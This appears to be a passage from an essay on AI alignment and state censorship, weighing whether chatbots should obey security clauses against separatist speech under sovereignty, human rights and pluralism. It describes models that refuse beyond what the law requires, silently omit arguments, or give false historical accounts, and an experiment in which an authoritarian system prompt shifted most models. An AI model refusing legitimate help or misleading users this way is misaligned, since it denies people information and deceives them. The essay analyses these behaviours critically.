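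A defender of sovereignty will ask who decides that a practice is oppressive. If outsiders do, they impose their values just as the foreign company did. Gabriel looks for an answer in human rights, which people can endorse for different reasons. One person may think life is sacred, while another sees rights as part of a contract between citizen and state. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought all contain justifications for human rights. Even the initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes democracy and freedom among humanity's "common values", though we can't assume that the ministry means the same things by those words as Gabriel does.

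Gabriel sees two problems with this answer. Human rights mainly govern the relationship between states and individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a machine. They also give little guidance on most of what a model does. Neither problem matters much here, because the dispute is between a state and a citizen, over whether the state may stop the citizen from reading an explanation or organising a petition.

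Another objection to the state's claim does not depend on agreement about rights. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask when a model's constraints coerce its users. Their example is a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat for moral reasons. The refusal doesn't coerce someone who can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher. It may coerce people if everybody has to shop through that assistant. In that case, whoever set the constraint is the coercer, since the AI is only the means.

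On this account, a state can coerce chatbot users more easily than a company can. A user who dislikes Claude's refusal to write a flyer can try Grok, but a clause that binds every public service in a country is meant to leave users no alternative. China can also block foreign services. The complaint that foreign companies impose values on people who never chose them therefore applies more strongly to the state's own rule.

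The first of the defender's two decent replies is that the choice between companies is narrower than it looks, because Ball and Hackemann describe a market in which a handful of firms, mostly American and Chinese, make the decisions for everyone. This is a good reason to build more models like TAIDE, but it does little to justify binding them all to one rule.

The other reply is that democratic alternatives lack a secure foundation too. Steingrüber and Baum point out that any vote on a model's values rests on an assumption, such as that all votes count equally, which some of those affected could reasonably reject. Keeping only what everybody can agree on may leave too little to regulate anything. Critics of the state should admit this, but a ruler who never asked the citizens still lacks their consent, even if consent is hard to establish elsewhere.

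The state could also rely on the authority of law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Gabriel (2026), propose law as a source of values for AI because legislators make it through public procedures, courts test it on real disputes, and both can change it. They much prefer this to rules that a company writes in private. But they base their argument on democracies under the rule of law and treat compliance as a minimum. They are certain that a robustly aligned system would disobey laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination.

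Most security clauses are not like that, and Kolt and colleagues are less sure about ordinary unjust laws. A model that chose for itself which laws to follow would be unpredictable and could weaken the rule of law, which is a serious argument for obeying the state. They suggest that models fall back on international human rights where domestic law violates them. The model then doesn't have to judge whether every statute is just, though someone still has to interpret the rights.

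Public acceptance might be a stronger argument for the state. Abiri considers power legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that it is rightful, and a Chinese official could argue that many citizens accept limits on separatist speech. But people can only accept or reject what they can see, which is why Abiri counts opacity as a defect in legitimacy. Anyone can read Article 4 of China's Interim Measures, but the keywords and test questions that determine a chatbot's answers are largely hidden from its users, so users who accept the article have not accepted much of how providers apply it.

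### Pluralism between countries and within them

Researchers on "pluralistic alignment" start from much the same complaint as the defenders of sovereignty. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an alternative to a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) summarises three forms of it, which would treat an argument about a region's independence differently:

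- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the full range of reasonable answers, so it would set out the case for independence and the case against.
- A steerable model adopts a perspective on request and would write for either side.
- A distributional model gives answers in the proportions found in a population. If a fifth of the country favoured independence, about a fifth of its answers would too.

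A government could call its national model an example of steerable pluralism because the model is steered towards the country's own values. It could then argue that the world becomes more diverse when each country's chatbot represents a different civilisation. A traveller would get a variety of answers, but someone who never leaves the country would get only one. A clause against separatist content also excludes the pro-independence view from all three kinds of model.

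Pluralism also depends on who draws up the list of options. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes variety in a model's answers from what it calls procedural pluralism, which concerns who has the authority to frame a problem, what evidence counts, and how people can revise or appeal a decision. A chatbot might offer five views on regional autonomy and leave out independence because an official had classified it as extremism. Its answers would look varied, but people who disagreed with the classification would have had no say in it.

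### Is a security clause a legitimate limit?

A state can have the right to regulate speech and still use it badly. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins, and that any assessor's background will affect the answer. They therefore use the word "misuse" only when alignment methods violate internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or when the methods serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decisions.

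Many security clauses, as governments now write them, fail the first of these criteria, since a ban on anything that "undermines national unity" is much broader than the three-part test allows. Ball and Hackemann appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to which virtually all states are formally committed, so China cannot dismiss the criterion merely because it never ratified the Covenant. The second criterion also applies to companies and would rule out an owner secretly adjusting a chatbot to suit his own politics, so critics of foreign companies have reason to support it.

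Defenders of these clauses often reply, correctly, that democracies restrict outputs too. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, India's section 152 covers encouraging "feelings of separatist activities", and Ball and Hackemann themselves list the Trump administration's pressure on companies over diversity among current attempts to influence models. *AuAu* (2026) tested models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China for traits such as submission to authority and support for harm that authorities have sanctioned. It found substantial authoritarian tendencies in all of them, and a model's origin did not predict how strong these tendencies were.

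This reply refutes the view that only authoritarian governments interfere with models, but it does not show that all restrictions are alike. A ban on inciting an attack and a ban on harming the nation's image forbid different things, whoever enacts them. Democracies usually have independent courts that can strike a restriction down. Ball and Hackemann present this as an argument against their own warning, then note that it depends on a strong rule of law and on states being able to enforce their rules, even on foreign models.

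A critic who uses human rights as the standard has to apply it to democracies as well. The UN Human Rights Committee objects to general bans on mistaken opinions about the past, so even a law against Holocaust denial may go too far by its standard, although the European Court of Human Rights has let such convictions stand. India's section on separatist feelings looks even harder to justify. If democracies fail the test, their rules need changing too.

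### What would follow if the premises were true

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. A state may be entitled to set some limits, but others also have claims on a model. Users have a claim to help and information, and the provider has some freedom to decide what its model writes. Vietnam's AI law lists both human rights and national security without ranking them, so a model that protected only security would neglect part of that law. The premises show at most that the model is aligned with the state on this point.

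The argument also does not cover a model that goes further than the clause, as several Chinese models do when they refuse to help someone write in support of government policy. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues generally that agreement on a fair procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place. Even if an elected assembly approved a narrow clause after a long public debate, a badly trained model could still apply it to every mention of the region.

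The argument is therefore strongest when the clause covers only incitement to violence, citizens can remove the government that adopted it, and the model does no more than the clause requires. It is much weaker when the clause is vague and the public cannot challenge it.

### Obedience, honesty and respect for rights

People who disagree about whether a model is aligned are often judging it by different standards. A model is obedient if it does what its rules require, whether a state or a provider wrote them. It is honest with the user if it doesn't mislead her about what it has left out or why. It respects her rights if it doesn't withhold information or help that human rights law entitles her to seek without state interference.

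The table shows how these standards apply to the separatist movement, most of whose members campaign peacefully. In every row but the last, the user lives in a country whose clause bans all content that threatens territorial integrity.

| What the model does | Obedience | Honesty | Respect for rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly refuses to help with the petition and cites the law | Yes | Yes, if the law is the real reason | No |
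| Explains the movement but silently omits its arguments | Yes | No | No |
| States that the movement has only ever been violent | Yes, if the rules require the official account | No | No |
| Refuses to write the call for an armed attack | Yes | Yes, if it gives no false reason | Yes |
| Refuses the same petition to a user in Melbourne, citing the clause | Yes, if the provider applies the rule everywhere | No, if it implies that the clause binds her | No, though another model may help |

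The call for an attack does not help distinguish the standards, because a censor and a human rights lawyer would agree on it. The same is true of similar examples that a provider uses to demonstrate its model's alignment.

The open refusal shows that a model can be honest with a user without respecting her rights. It treats her as an adult who can look for help elsewhere, but how much this helps her depends on whether other help is available. She loses only a few minutes if she can open a foreign chatbot, but if the clause binds every service she can reach, she still has no petition, even though she knows exactly what the state has denied her.

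A model that silently omits information on the state's behalf is obedient but not honest. Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which makes information unavailable, from manipulation, which influences people, often without their knowledge, and they consider manipulation the subtler danger. A chatbot's omissions differ from a newspaper's, though a defender might compare the two because every newspaper leaves things out. Readers of a party newspaper usually know whose paper it is, and they haven't asked it a direct question about the movement's arguments, whereas the chatbot's user has asked one and received something that looks like an answer.

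The false statement is hardest to defend on the state's own terms, because the initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "spreading disinformation". A government can reply that its account of history is the true one. Where historians really disagree, a model can be honest by attributing each view, including the government's, to those who hold it. That does not excuse a model that describes the "Tank Man" photograph as a military parade. Such an answer may also be disobedient, since China's Interim Measures also call for steps to make output more accurate.

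The case of the user in Melbourne shows that obedience and sovereignty are separate issues. Her chatbot may follow its provider's rules perfectly, yet neither she nor Australia's parliament ever accepted the restriction. Tang quotes the Oversight Board's warning about "extending the long arm of restrictive governments across borders". Anyone who objects to imposing Californian values on users in Hanoi should object to this as well, and the Chinese initiative's rule that suppliers obey the laws of the countries they supply supports the same objection. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, raise a related concern, that China is exporting its model of AI governance. But a foreign parliament that copies Chinese rules has at least chosen them, while nobody in Australia made any decision about the petition.

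### What each view would have a developer write

All of these views would let a developer write a rule against helping with the armed attack. They differ on the explanation, the petition, and what the developer owes the public.

Someone who takes sovereignty seriously would tell the model to follow the law of the user's country and to apply no other country's law there. This is difficult because several countries' laws might apply. Kolt and colleagues list possibilities including the law where the servers are, where the developer or user is, and where the people affected live. A Chinese company's model might run on a server in Singapore for a Thai student in Brisbane. The developer would also have to keep the restrictions out of any weights it publishes, or accept that it is exporting them. Inside the country, the model would refuse the petition if the clause covers it, but it would not be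 entitled to refuse anything beyond what the clause covers.

If law is only a minimum, the developer must also decide what to do when a law is unjust. It could follow Kolt and colleagues and specify that human rights prevail over domestic laws that violate them. They would also give outside researchers access to the model's specification and the system prompt in use, with trade secrets removed if necessary, and to decisions such as which jurisdiction's law the model follows. To satisfy them, OpenAI would have to add much more about unjust laws to its specification, which makes an exception for legal compliance.

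A developer who puts human rights first would have the model explain the movement's case and help with the petition in every country. A regulator may then block the service, leaving its users with no help at all. Under a binding order, the developer might compromise by having the model refuse openly, but would have to describe the refusal as a restriction on the user's rights rather than a safety measure.

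Pluralists would instead require the model to present the arguments for and against independence, and to help supporters of either with a petition. The procedural version would require the developer to let people outside the company, including members of the movement, challenge how the rules define extremism. Abiri also wants stable public principles that state what a model will not do, reasons that ordinary people can follow, and an impartial review of disputed decisions. He would like public institutions that people already recognise to help set the rules. On his view, a parliament could therefore write a security clause into a model's rules, as long as citizens could see and contest it.

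Bare obedience is the easiest rule to write, because the developer only has to tell the model to follow whoever is in charge. It is also the riskiest to rely on, because a model trained to do whatever the authorities ask will obey the next government just as readily, including one that has cancelled elections. When *AuAu* added a simple authoritarian system prompt, authoritarian tendencies increased greatly, and only two of 17 models were robust.

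To be honest, the model would also have to never present a restricted answer as a complete one. Even that can conflict with the law. Blocking orders in India are confidential, so a provider that told users about one might break the rules. The model could still say that it cannot help with something, without giving the reason.
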